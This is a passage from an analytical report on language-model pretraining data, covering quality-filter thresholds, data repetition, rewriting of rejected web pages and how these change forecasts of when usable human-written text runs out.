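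Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 training runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters. The average error was 0.15% and the maximum was 0.96%. Doubling the information lowers the predicted loss by only 3%, so an error of 0.96% corresponds to misjudging the information by about a quarter. On 25 held-out mixtures, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to separate promising mixtures from poor ones but not to rank similar mixtures reliably.

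A developer can use the formula to search for the best mixture without training a model for each candidate. The table shows some of the results for a developer with 500 billion unique tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | From the best 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% | From the lower 60% | Passes over the best 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 200 billion | 92.6% | 6.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7 |
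| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 49.6% | 49.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 7 billion | 200 billion | 61.9% | 37.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 39.5% | 38.7% | 21.4% | 0.4% | 16 |

A small model on a short run should learn almost entirely from the best 5% of the text. The larger model on the longer run should draw on the best 40%, while repeating the very best text far more often than the rest. The team tested one recommended mixture, taken almost equally from the top two groups, by training a 2.5-billion-parameter model on it. This mixture beat the team's preset ones.

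Two choices by the researchers limit what these recommendations can show about thresholds. First, they required every group to supply at least as much of the mixture as the group below it. In both rows for 1 trillion training tokens, the top two shares are nearly equal, so this rule may be keeping the share of the best text so high on long runs. Second, they left the worst 20% out of all their preset mixtures. The formula assigns that text a value of about 0.01 by extrapolating from the better groups, and the study cannot show whether a large enough run would benefit from that text.

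*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found a smaller effect of model size. In its experiments, the best number of repeats for a good source depended mostly on how predictable the text was, and was higher for more predictable text. It depended somewhat on model size and hardly at all on the fraction of unique good data. If the best number of repeats is roughly fixed, a source can supply only a roughly fixed number of training tokens, and a developer with a larger training budget has to find the rest elsewhere.

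### Training on an unfiltered crawl

Mohri and colleagues tested this trend at its extreme. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's 240T-token pool. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with the output of five filters: the English, repetition and stop-word filters, and the full RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline recipes. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, allowing many passes over the text, and measured each model's loss on three validation sets.

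Small models did better with filtered text, but once models were large enough and trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions. To count as better, a model trained on unfiltered text had to beat the best loss that the filtered text could produce after any amount of training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text beat the best RefinedWeb result after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample.

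The strict filters left very little text, which could by itself explain why the unfiltered sample did better. The RefinedWeb recipe kept about 87 million tokens of the smallest sample and the DCLM-Baseline recipe only about 14 million, which a large model can memorise. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough, so the shortage of text cannot by itself explain the result for this filter at this scale. A developer with a fixed crawl faces the same shortage after filtering, so the experiment was partly meant to measure its effect.

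The researchers then deliberately degraded the data, adding random strings in one set of tests and documents with shuffled words in another. Sufficiently large and well-trained models tolerated such additions, and some benefited. For a 330-million-parameter model, training on the sample plus twice as much shuffled text gave a lower average loss on ordinary web pages than training on the sample alone. Shuffled text may help because it still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "lava" and "eruption" in an article about volcanoes.

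This seems to conflict with Subramanyam and colleagues' finding that damaged documents added almost nothing. But they trained their models for only one pass over the data, with no shortage of clean text. They also replaced words with random ones, which destroys more information than shuffling.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of why model size matters. In it, the training data contains several unrelated tasks. A small model has room to represent only some of them, so junk can displace something useful. A model with enough room can represent every task and loses nothing by learning the junk as well.

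The argument assumes that the model can always tell which task it is facing. At the first word of a document, it can't yet tell whether the rest is shuffled, and in one experiment the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage there. This probably matters little in practice, since people seldom use a language model to predict a document's first word.

### The extrapolation to 240 trillion tokens

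As the unfiltered sample grew, models needed much more training before it gave better results than filtered text. The 1-billion-parameter model reached this point after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten over 10 billion. A sample 15 times as large thus required about 150 times as much training. With an 80-million-parameter model, the researchers found such a point for the smallest sample but not for the largest.

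Larger models needed fewer passes, and the extrapolation to the full pool relies on this. Mohri and colleagues chose a point for each model size in two ways, first by assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from DeepSeek V4, and then by assuming four passes over the data. They then fitted a curve relating the size of the pool to the compute at which it would beat RefinedWeb. Both methods gave about 10³⁰ FLOP for the full 240T tokens.

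The agreement is less reassuring because the two methods imply very different training runs. At 6 operations per parameter per token, 10³⁰ FLOP is enough for either of these runs.

| Assumption | Passes over 240T tokens | Tokens processed | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | about 42 | 10,000T | 17 trillion parameters |
| Four passes | 4 | 960T | 174 trillion parameters |

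The first run would train on the web more than forty times over. The second would use five or six tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal 20. Neither run resembles current practice, but both could lie on the same curve, because a larger model needs fewer passes.

The curves fit the points almost perfectly, but there are only a few points, at most one for each model size, and the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. Some crossings are also predictions, because when a model had not overtaken the filtered text by the end of training, the researchers extended its loss curve to estimate when it would.

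Training the 7-billion-parameter model at 600 tokens per parameter would require about 4.2 trillion tokens and 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The longest runs took two or three days on one machine with eight GPUs, which provides far too little compute for that. Any data point at that scale must come from the fitted curves rather than from a completed run.

A crossing at 10³⁰ FLOP would require about 2,000 times the compute that Mohri and colleagues attribute to the largest current training runs, and 20 times the compute at the central exhaustion date. They expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck. The extrapolation also compares raw text only with RefinedWeb, so it does not show that raw text would beat every filter. A very mild filter, one that removed only the worst tenth of the pool, might still beat the raw text at 10³⁰ FLOP.

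### Repetition, benchmarks and copies

Stronger weight decay might have helped the filtered datasets more than the unfiltered samples, because it helps mainly with repeated text and the models repeated the smaller filtered datasets more. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, while Kim and colleagues had found a best value of 3.2 for their larger models on 200 million tokens. A higher value might have let models trained on filtered text reach a lower loss, and the crossings might then have come later. The unfiltered samples would probably have benefited too, so the size of the shift is unknown.

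Even with tuned weight decay, the validation loss sometimes began to rise after 100 or more passes. If the loss rises before the unfiltered text has caught up, the crossing never happens. The researchers therefore treated predicted crossings beyond about 120 passes as unreliable.

Validation loss may also favour unfiltered text, since a model that has seen the whole web should be better at predicting varied text. Developers usually choose filters to raise benchmark scores, and Nait Saada and colleagues had shown that a filter can do that while making a model worse at predicting even the good examples. Mohri and colleagues found roughly the same trends on three benchmarks, which covered physical reasoning, school science and social situations, but the results were much noisier. The evidence for the claim is therefore weaker on benchmarks, the measure developers care about most.

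The experiments used only dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parameters for each token, and the researchers acknowledge that such models may be more sensitive to bad data. They also did not test post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or schedules that save the best text for last. With such a schedule, a developer can accept poor text early and still benefit from good text at the end.

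The small samples also lack most of the web's duplicates. To measure how much harm duplicates can do, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text in which copies of a small set of documents made up 10% of the training tokens. At the compute-optimal training length, the damage depended on how many times each document occurred and on model size.

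| Model size | Most harmful number of copies | Compute that would give the same loss without copies |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | about 1,400 | 81% |
| 344 million parameters | about 155 | 67% |

The percentages are approximate because they rely on a curve fitted to six runs. Repeating many documents very few times did less harm than repeating documents an intermediate number of times. In general, repeating a few documents a huge number of times also did less harm. Larger models were harmed more, and the most harmful number of copies was lower for them. The fitted trend would put that number at about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, though such a model is twenty times as large as any in the study.

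Mohri and colleagues don't expect the extra duplicates in the full pool to change their general conclusions, especially because their models repeat the data anyway. That reply is only partly convincing, because multiple passes over a dataset spread the repetition evenly, while web duplicates concentrate it on certain pages. However, a developer can remove copies without judging page quality. The experiments by Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore support deduplicating the crawl, but don't settle whether a large model should also train on every distinct page.

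### False text is a different problem

A model can learn to recognise spam and ignore it, but a false statement in a well-written article looks like any other statement. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a page that names Copenhagen as the capital of France. A model trained on enough such pages would learn the wrong answer, and making the model larger would not prevent this.

To see how common such pages are, they searched Common Crawl for text related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify the results. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.00. Most of the documents did neither.

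The paper also derives when a filter would help with such errors. If p is the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, the improvement in the model's loss is

improvement = −ln(p + (1 − p) × r).

Here r is the share of the wrong text that passes the filter, divided by the share of the right text that passes. The filter helps if r is below 1. In medical genetics, p is about 0.92, counting only documents that take a side. A perfect filter, with r at 0, would improve the loss by about 0.08. If right and wrong answers were equally common, the improvement would be 0.69. A strict filter can do harm if it removes nearly all the right pages on a subject, because r then rises above 1.

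This is reasonable evidence that errors are rare in these academic subjects. But the researchers chose subjects whose unusual keywords make relevant pages easy to find, and they describe the study as very brief. Pages about diets, investments or elections may contain many more falsehoods. Common quality filters don't check facts, so an article that states a falsehood in clear, educational prose could score highly.

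### A usable share that depends on the budget

The share of web text worth keeping depends on the training budget as well as the text. Under the InfoLaw recommendations, a page ranked in the 30th percentile from the top is almost useless to a 1.2-billion-parameter model training on 200 billion tokens, but belongs in the mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model training on 1 trillion. The 2024 forecast instead applies one range, 10–40%, to runs of every size.

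If Mohri and colleagues are right about very large runs, the usable share of the raw stock approaches 100% as compute grows, excluding copies and perhaps false text. But text counts as usable here if adding it helps at all, even if it helps much less than good text would.

Keeping all of the cleaned English text instead of the best 40% multiplies the number of tokens by 2.5. The fitted InfoLaw values for each quality group suggest that it adds only about 14% to the information available, though this is a rough estimate and the value for the worst 20% is extrapolated. A forecaster who raised the retention share to 100% would also have to discount most of the added tokens heavily.

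## Rewriting rejected text so that it can be used

Developers can have a language model rewrite a poor page, keeping its content but changing its form, instead of discarding the page or training on it unchanged. This method is known as rephrasing or recycling. Developers then filter the new versions and mix the best of them with the original text that had already passed the quality filter.

### One pipeline step by step

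In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a recycling pipeline called ReWire around the DCLM filter. In their smallest experiment, they started with 72 billion tokens of web text that had already gone through rule-based filters and deduplication. The DCLM classifier selected the best 10%, or 7.2 billion tokens, which they kept unchanged.

A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 then rewrote every page in the pool, including the accepted ones. The prompt presented each page as a draft, with instructions to work out the draft's purpose, then plan and write an improved version, using details from the draft where they helped.

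Suppose a rejected page reads: "hard water = scale in kettle!! half vinegar half water, boil, leave 1 hr, rinse TWICE trust me. SUBSCRIBE for 10 best kettles". The model might rewrite it as: "Hard water leaves limescale in a kettle. To remove it, boil equal parts of vinegar and water in the kettle, leave the mixture for an hour, and rinse twice." It might also add that the acid in vinegar dissolves limescale, which is true and useful but wasn't on the page.

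A second classifier scored the rewritten pages. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on the same good examples as DCLM's classifier, but with random rewritten pages in place of random web pages. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of the rewritten text, another 7.2 billion tokens, and combined it with the original selection. If both versions of a page passed, the training set included both.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

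Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rephrasing the Web*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to paraphrase pages from C4 in four styles: very simple language, the style of Wikipedia, dense and difficult prose, and questions with answers. They then trained 1.3-billion-parameter models for 300 billion tokens. Adding rewritten text to 85 billion tokens of C4 raised average accuracy on eight general tasks from 47.4% to 49.4%. Training on 170 billion tokens of C4 alone gave 47.3%, so adding more original text did not produce the same gain. But C4 was already filtered, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewriting rejected pages.

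Su and colleagues rewrote both low-quality and high-quality pages for Nemotron-CC, and tested the two separately with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Rewriting the low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia raised average accuracy on ten tasks from 52.5% to 54.0%. Replacing four of eight passes over the high-quality pages with rewritten versions raised accuracy from 55.8% to 56.7%.

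Nguyen and colleagues also compared recycling with having twice as much web text to select from. The scores are averages over DCLM's 22 main tasks, where random guessing again scores 0.

| Model size | Training tokens | Best 10% of original text | The same plus rewritten text | Best 10% of a pool twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 55.9 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
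| 7 billion | 138 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
| 7 billion | 276 billion | 45.6 | 47.9 | 47.4 |

The result for 3 billion parameters comes from a mixture with 60% original text. An equal mixture scored only 36.4, so most of that gain depended on the proportions.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recycling could double the number of usable tokens in a pool. In the first three rows, where the models made only four passes over the smaller selection, doubling the supply of good original text added just 0.5 to 0.7 points. So most of recycling's 2.5-point gain in the third row probably comes from something other than a larger supply, such as clearer presentation or knowledge that the rewriter added. In the last row, where the models made eight passes, doubling the supply added 1.8 points and recycling added 2.3. A fairer test of recycling as a substitute for scarce text would use even more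 passes.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks. In the table, "good" pages are FineWeb pages with an educational rating of 4 or 5, and "poor" pages are those rated 0 or 1. A 1-billion-parameter model rewrote the pages as tutorials.

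| First half of the training text | Second half | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good pages | Good pages | 11.8 |
| Good pages | Rewritten good pages | 14.3 |
| Good pages | Rewritten poor pages | 13.0 |
| Poor pages | Poor pages | 8.8 |
| Poor pages | Rewritten poor pages | 9.6 |

Replacing half of the good text with rewritten poor text raised the score by 1.2 points, which is strong evidence that rewriting can make poor pages useful. But rewritten good pages scored 1.3 points higher than rewritten poor ones, a difference larger than the whole gain from using the poor ones. Niklaus and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the source matters little when the other half of the text is good therefore seems too strong. A model trained on ordinary DCLM text without rewriting scored 13.8. The format also made a large difference, as rewriting good pages as mathematical word problems instead of tutorials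 raised the score from 14.3 to 15.3.

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, found much less benefit from rewriting poor pages. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter English model on Portuguese text and tested it on 44 tasks. Rewriting added 3.4 points when the source pages were good and only 0.5 when they were poor.

Differences in method could explain why the two results disagree. Almeida and colleagues mixed the rewritten poor pages with the poor originals, and the last two rows of the table above show a similarly small gain from that mix. They also kept all the rewritten text instead of filtering it again. Rewritten poor pages seem to work best when added to good text. The Portuguese evidence is also fairly weak, because it comes from single runs and because a model of 1.1 billion parameters did about as well when trained on the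 unrewritten poor pages as on the rewritten good ones.

### How much of the added text came from rejected pages

About 82% of the documents that Nguyen and colleagues added came from pages that the DCLM filter would have discarded. This share is high largely because those pages made up 90% of the pool. If rewriting had removed every difference in quality, they would have supplied about 90% of the added documents. Roughly 9% of the rejected pages produced a rewritten version that passed, compared with 18% of the accepted ones.

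The share of selected rewritten text that comes from rejected pages varies a lot between methods. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) trained small rewriters by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The score was higher for text that was better written and closer to the original in meaning, structure and length. The share was 63.5% with this method, 42.5% with Wikipedia-style paraphrasing, and 31.0% with prompting an untrained rewriter. These figures are not directly comparable with the 82%, because Yu and Xiong scored rewritten pages with the original DCLM classifier.

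Su and colleagues generated 336 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC by rewriting low-quality pages and about 1.5 trillion by rewriting high-quality ones, so only 18% of the rewritten text came from low-quality pages. A large amount of synthetic text in a dataset therefore does not mean that its builders recovered much rejected material.

### Recovered information and new versions of good pages

Rewriting a rejected page can add information that the training set would otherwise lack, whereas rewriting an accepted page adds a second version of text already in the set. That second version may teach a model more than repeating the original would. Most of the experiments mix these two effects.

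Yu and Xiong came closest to separating them, with models of 400 million parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens.

| Text added to the selected original text | Score on 22 tasks | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | – |
| Rewritten versions of any page | 21.7 | 100% |
| Rewritten versions of rejected pages only | 21.1 | 77% |
| Questions and answers based on accepted pages only | 20.8 | 70% |

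Text from rejected pages and text from accepted pages can evidently replace each other to a large extent, so the gain can't be split into 77% from recovered information and 23% from new versions. When the researchers left out the accepted pages, they filled the gap with more rewritten text from rejected ones. The last row shows that accepted pages alone can also supply most of the gain, although that run used a different and larger rewriter.

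The experiment shows that rejected pages are enough to produce most of the benefit. The benefit may not come from information on those pages, because the rewriter also adds a clear style and its own knowledge. A useful control would be text that the same rewriter produced when given only each page's topic.

There is some evidence that the rewriter's knowledge isn't the main cause. Niklaus and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter rewriter produced better training text than a 27-billion-parameter one, which presumably has far more knowledge. But knowledge may matter for particular tasks. In most of Yu and Xiong's comparisons, ReWire's 70-billion-parameter rewriter gave better results on world knowledge than their own 1-billion-parameter one.

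### Invented facts, lost variety and cost

Some pages contain nothing to recover. Nguyen and colleagues describe a spam page made of unrelated rare words and search phrases about inserting Excel into OneNote, a note-taking program. The rewriter turned it into an orderly guide with three methods for inserting a spreadsheet. Only the topic came from the page. The second filter would not detect this because it scores the new version without comparing it with the old one.

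Smaller additions are harder to notice. In another of their examples, the original page recommends surgery without blood transfusions mainly because it costs less. The rewritten page also claims that avoiding transfusions reduces the risk of complications.

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether such additions made the trained models less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rewritten text raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 23.4% to 26.6%. This gain is reassuring about the overall effect, but the test does not measure how many rewritten pages contain errors. Su and colleagues did not verify the facts in their rewritten text, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.2% to 47.1% when they rewrote the low-quality pages. In the Portuguese study, rewriting good pages lowered the general knowledge score from 48.2 to 44.8.

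A rewriter can preserve content much better if it is trained with a reward for doing so. Yu and Xiong compared 30,000 pages with their rewritten versions and found that the new versions supported 95% of the original key points. They also tried using the DCLM classifier's score as the reward for good writing, but the rewriter learned to use an academic tone, which raised the score without necessarily improving the text.

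Rewritten text is also less varied. Nguyen and colleagues found fewer distinct word pairs in it than in the same amount of web text. Niklaus and colleagues found that 7,619 of 10,000 word problems from one rewriter began identically. Another rewriter followed the instructions less reliably but produced more varied text, and models trained on its output did better. A model trained on tutorials alone scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for one trained on tutorials mixed with web pages, so the method still needs original text.

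The computing time depends mainly on the size of the model that does the rewriting. ReWire needs about 88,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to generate 100 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to create FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, which took about 3,000 hours per 100 billion tokens.

The compute needed for rewriting is a much bigger obstacle for small models than for large ones. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens takes less than 200 H100-hours, while rewriting the 72-billion-token pool with ReWire takes about 63,000. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size at the forecast's central exhaustion date, would take about 35 billion H100-hours. Generating 380T tokens with ReWire and keeping the best tenth would add only about 1% to that.

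### Whether rewritten text counts as human text

The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues concerns text that people wrote. A model produces rewritten text from a human-written original, so a forecaster could reasonably include rewritten text or leave it out.

The argument for including rewritten text is that its content comes from a person. In the kettle example, a person discovered that the method works and published it, and the machine only tidied up the explanation. Ordinary pipelines also alter human text when they remove menus, advertisements and badly formed lines. A forecaster who leaves out the kettle page would treat its information as unusable even though a developer can use it.

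The argument for excluding rewritten text from the stock is that a machine can write any number of versions of one page. Su and colleagues turned 451 billion tokens of good text into 1.5 trillion, and further prompts would have produced more. If every version counted, the stock would no longer measure how much people had written. The rewriter also probably learned any facts it adds from human pages already in the stock, so those facts would be counted twice. The OneNote guide would count as recovered human text, although no person had written any of its instructions on the spam page.

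A sensible compromise is to count the source page once, at its original length, if a faithful rewrite passes the filter. Further rewrites reuse the same material, so they belong in the repetition multiplier. This would raise the retention share without increasing the raw stock with each new paraphrase.

Rewriting rejected text can considerably enlarge a strictly filtered stock. Filtering the indexed web with the DCLM-Baseline recipe would leave an estimated 38T tokens. ReWire adds the equivalent of about 8.2% of the pool's pages to the 10% already accepted.

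| Treatment of rewritten text | Estimated stock |
|---|---|
| Exclude it | 38T |
| Count each recovered source page once | 38T × 1.82 ≈ 69T |
| Count all the selected rewritten tokens | 38T × 2 = 76T |

The middle figure depends on rejected pages being about as long as accepted ones and on the selected versions being faithful, so it is probably too high for a rewriter that invents material. Both larger figures also depend on where the developer sets the second cutoff. When Yu and Xiong lowered their cutoff to double the amount of recycled text, from 7.2 to 14.4 billion tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did about as well as before. Tripling the amount made the model worse, probably because the extra text was lower quality.

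## How far the exhaustion date moves with the threshold

Rewriting rejected pages could raise the stock of usable text from the estimated 38T tokens that survive the DCLM-Baseline recipe to about 69T. That would postpone exhaustion by only about eight months if datasets keep growing as the 2024 forecast assumes. At that growth rate, even a large change in the stock moves the date only slightly, which also limits the effect of changing the quality threshold.

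### Converting a larger stock into years

Suppose that the largest training dataset contains D tokens today and the effective stock contains S. The dataset grows by g orders of magnitude a year and the stock by s, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The two are equal after

t = log₁₀(S/D) ÷ (g − s)

years. Multiplying the stock by k adds log₁₀(k) to the top of the fraction, which gives

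delay = log₁₀(k) ÷ (g − s).

The delay in the exhaustion date depends only on the ratio between the shares of the web that two thresholds keep. Relaxing a filter to keep 4% of the web instead of 1% delays exhaustion as much as relaxing it from 10% to 40%, although the second change adds ten times as many tokens.

In their 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.4 times, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.48. The stock grows by up to 10% a year, and the midpoint of 5% is about 0.02 orders of magnitude. Raising the usable share from 10% to 40% therefore delays exhaustion by about 1.6 years if the stock doesn't grow and 1.7 if it grows by 5%. Raising it from 1% to 100% delays exhaustion by about 5.3 years with a fixed stock. The estimates below leave out growth in the stock because it makes so little difference.

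The table applies the rule to the indexed web's 510T tokens. It assumes that repeating the text triples its value and that keeping 20%, the middle of the forecasters' range, corresponds to their median date of 2028. The shares for named filters assume that text in other languages passes as often as English text.

| Share of text kept | Filter or assumption | Effective stock | Change in years | Exhaustion date |
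|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 15T | −3.4 | 2024.6 |
| 3% | FineWeb-Edu | 46T | −2.2 | 2025.8 |
| 7.4% | DCLM-Baseline recipe | 113T | −1.1 | 2026.9 |
| 10% | Bottom of the forecasters' range | 153T | −0.8 | 2027.2 |
| 20% | Middle of the range | 306T | 0 | 2028.0 |
| 40% | Top of the range | 612T | +0.8 | 2028.8 |
| 46% | RefinedWeb rules | 704T | +1.0 | 2029.0 |
| 100% | No filter | 1,530T | +1.8 | 2029.8 |

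The top row is easy to check, because Meta trained Llama 3 on 15T tokens in April 2024, a few months before the date in the table. At the other extreme, a developer who accepted every page on the indexed web would run out of text less than two years after the median forecast date.

The dates for strict filters are probably too early, because a developer with little text would repeat it more. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' repetition law, ten passes over the DCLM-Baseline share of the web would be worth 510T × 0.074 × 7.8 ≈ 294T tokens, which puts the date back at about 2028.

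The dates for loose filters are probably too late, because the table counts bad pages the same as good ones. By token count, keeping all the text instead of 40% of it adds about a year. But the InfoLaw values for each quality group suggest that keeping all of the cleaned English text instead of the best 40% adds only about 14% more information, which would make the stock last about two months longer. Both corrections move the dates closer together, so the threshold probably has a smaller effect than the table shows.

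### Why the two 2022 dates were so far apart

The low-quality stock in the 2022 forecast, at 740T words, was about 82 times as large as the high-quality stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated then that language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, which is 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. The rule gives a gap of

log₁₀(82) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 8.4 years,

and the medians they published under the historical projection are 7.9 years apart.

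Allowing for growth in the stock would widen the gap to more than nine years and make the match worse. The difference probably comes from the simulation, because the median of many simulated dates can differ from a date calculated from median inputs.

Under the compute projection, the same two stocks run out 16.4 years apart. That gap implies that datasets grow faster than the stock by an average of only 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, or about 31%. When demand grows more slowly, it takes longer to use up the extra text, so the exhaustion date depends more on which text counts as usable.

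Training compute has grown faster than the slow projection implies. With the stock growing by 7% a year, the projection implies that datasets grow by about 40% a year and, under the compute-optimal rule, that training compute roughly doubles each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. The 16-year gap therefore came as much from a cautious demand forecast as from the difference between good and bad text.

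### The 2024 dates and the four-year revision

The 2024 forecast's median date is 2028, when a compute-optimal run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 400T tokens. A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. If the largest dataset grows by a factor of 2.4 each year from Llama 3's 15T tokens in April 2024, it reaches 300T in late 2027 and 400T at the beginning of 2028.

Uncertainty about the stock explains only part of the forecast's 80% interval, which runs from 2026 to 2032. The 90% interval for the effective stock runs from 100T to 1,000T tokens, a tenfold range that moves the exhaustion date by 2.6 years. An 80% interval for the stock would move it by about two years. Most of the remaining width must come from uncertainty about how fast datasets will grow. That would also explain why the forecast's interval extends four years after the median but only two before it, since slow growth delays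 the date more than equally unlikely fast growth advances it.

The revision moved the date for good text by about four years, from 2024 to 2028. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the factors that Villalobos and colleagues gave for it, 5 for filtered web text and 2 to 5 for repetition, are worth

log₁₀(5 × 2) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6 years

at the low end and 3.7 at the high end. The quality factor alone accounts for 1.8 years.

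Most of the missing time probably comes from rounding in the factors, since the published stocks differ by a factor of 30, which corresponds to 3.9 years. Growth in the stock of 5% a year adds another two or three months. The starting and finishing dates are also approximate, because the 2022 medians were 2024.1 and 2024.5, while the new forecast gives only a whole year.

The demand forecast also changed, which moved the date earlier. If datasets had continued to grow at the 2022 rate, a stock 30 times as large would have postponed exhaustion by about 6.5 years, to around 2031. The faster growth rate shortened that delay by more than two years. Comparing only the two headline dates therefore understates how much the forecasters raised their estimate of usable text.

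### The threshold compared with other inputs

The rule lets us compare the threshold with the forecast's other uncertain inputs. The figures below come from applying the rule to the published ranges, except those for overtraining and non-public text. The row for dataset growth shows how long datasets would take to grow from Llama 3's 15T tokens to a stock of 300T.

| Input | Change | Effect on the exhaustion date |
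|---|---|---|
| Quality threshold | From 10% to 40% kept | 1.6 years later |
| Repetition multiplier | From 2 to 5 | 1.0 year later |
| Raw stock | From 130T to 2,100T tokens | 3.2 years later |
| Dataset growth | From 3.0 to 1.9 times a year | 2.1 years later |
| Overtraining | From none to 5 times | About 1 year earlier |
| Overtraining | From none to 100 times | About 3 years earlier |
| Non-public text | From excluded to included | About 1.5 years later |

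The raw stock affects the exhaustion date about twice as much as the threshold does when the threshold stays within the forecasters' range. Across a wider range of filters, the two have similar effects. Going from FineWeb-Edu to the RefinedWeb rules moves the date by 3.1 years.

Part of the uncertainty about the raw stock comes from pages in languages other than English. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but Villalobos and colleagues cite other estimates of 58.8% and 20% for the web as a whole. If the true figure is 20% and Common Crawl has missed pages in other languages, the web is 2.25 times as large as they assumed. That would delay the exhaustion date by 0.9 years, which they considered too small a change to affect their conclusions. By the same calculation, a threefold disagreement about which pages are good enough moves the date by only 1.3 years.

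If an overtrained model gets m times as many tokens per parameter as the compute-optimal rule recommends, its dataset at a given compute budget is

D = √(20 × m × C / 6),

which is √m times the usual size. Overtraining by 5 times makes the dataset 2.2 times as large, while 100 times makes it ten times as large. With compute growing by 4 to 5 times a year, compute-optimal datasets grow by 2.0 to 2.2 times, so these changes should bring exhaustion forward by about one year and three years. The dates that Villalobos and colleagues give for the two cases are 2027 and 2025.

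The forecasters chose these degrees of overtraining using a simple model of a developer's profits, in which users buy more answers when an AI model is better or cheaper. A smaller AI model costs less per answer, so overtraining is more profitable when customers are sensitive to price. Depending on the assumptions about demand, the most profitable choice ranged from almost no overtraining to about 100 times. They had no measurements of this demand, so the result shows what could be profitable but doesn't establish what developers will do.

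Disclosed models suggest that both degrees of overtraining are realistic, though at different scales. Epoch AI lists Llama 4 Behemoth as trained on 30T tokens with 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 5 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. It lists Qwen3's largest model at 36T tokens and only 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 80 times the optimal ratio. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the compute-optimal rule comes from models that use all of them. Overtraining a run as large as Behemoth's to the same degree as Qwen3 would require more than 100T tokens.

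A looser quality threshold can offset the effect of overtraining on the exhaustion date. A developer who now keeps 10% of web text would have to keep 22% to offset overtraining by a factor of 5, and 100% to offset overtraining by a factor of 100.

Adding other kinds of data delays exhaustion by similarly short periods. For closed platforms, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text a few sites hold and divided each amount by the site's share of internet traffic. The resulting totals range from 140T tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000T, based on Facebook, with a geometric mean of 760T. Adding 760T to the indexed web makes it 2.5 times as large and delays exhaustion by about a year under the rule. Private messages and email would add more, but much of the email is copies, and messages average only about 4.5 tokens each.

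After new text runs out, developers could keep improving models by making them larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with data limited to 300T tokens, this could still bring gains equivalent to those from up to 100 times more compute-optimal training. It would take 100 to 1,000 times more actual compute, and progress could continue at a slowing rate for three to six years. That would prolong improvement by more than moving the threshold from 10% to 40% would.

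### New dates with more recent growth rates

Epoch AI's newer growth rates for datasets differ. Its list of models gives 3.7 times a year for language datasets, while *AI in 2030* gives 2.7 times for general-purpose training. The faster datasets grow, the less the threshold changes the exhaustion date.

| Growth of datasets per year | From 10% to 40% kept | From 1% to 100% kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times (2022 historical projection) | 2.6 years | 8.7 years |
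| 2.4 times (2024 forecast) | 1.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 2.7 times (*AI in 2030*) | 1.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.7 times (list of models) | 1.1 years | 3.5 years |

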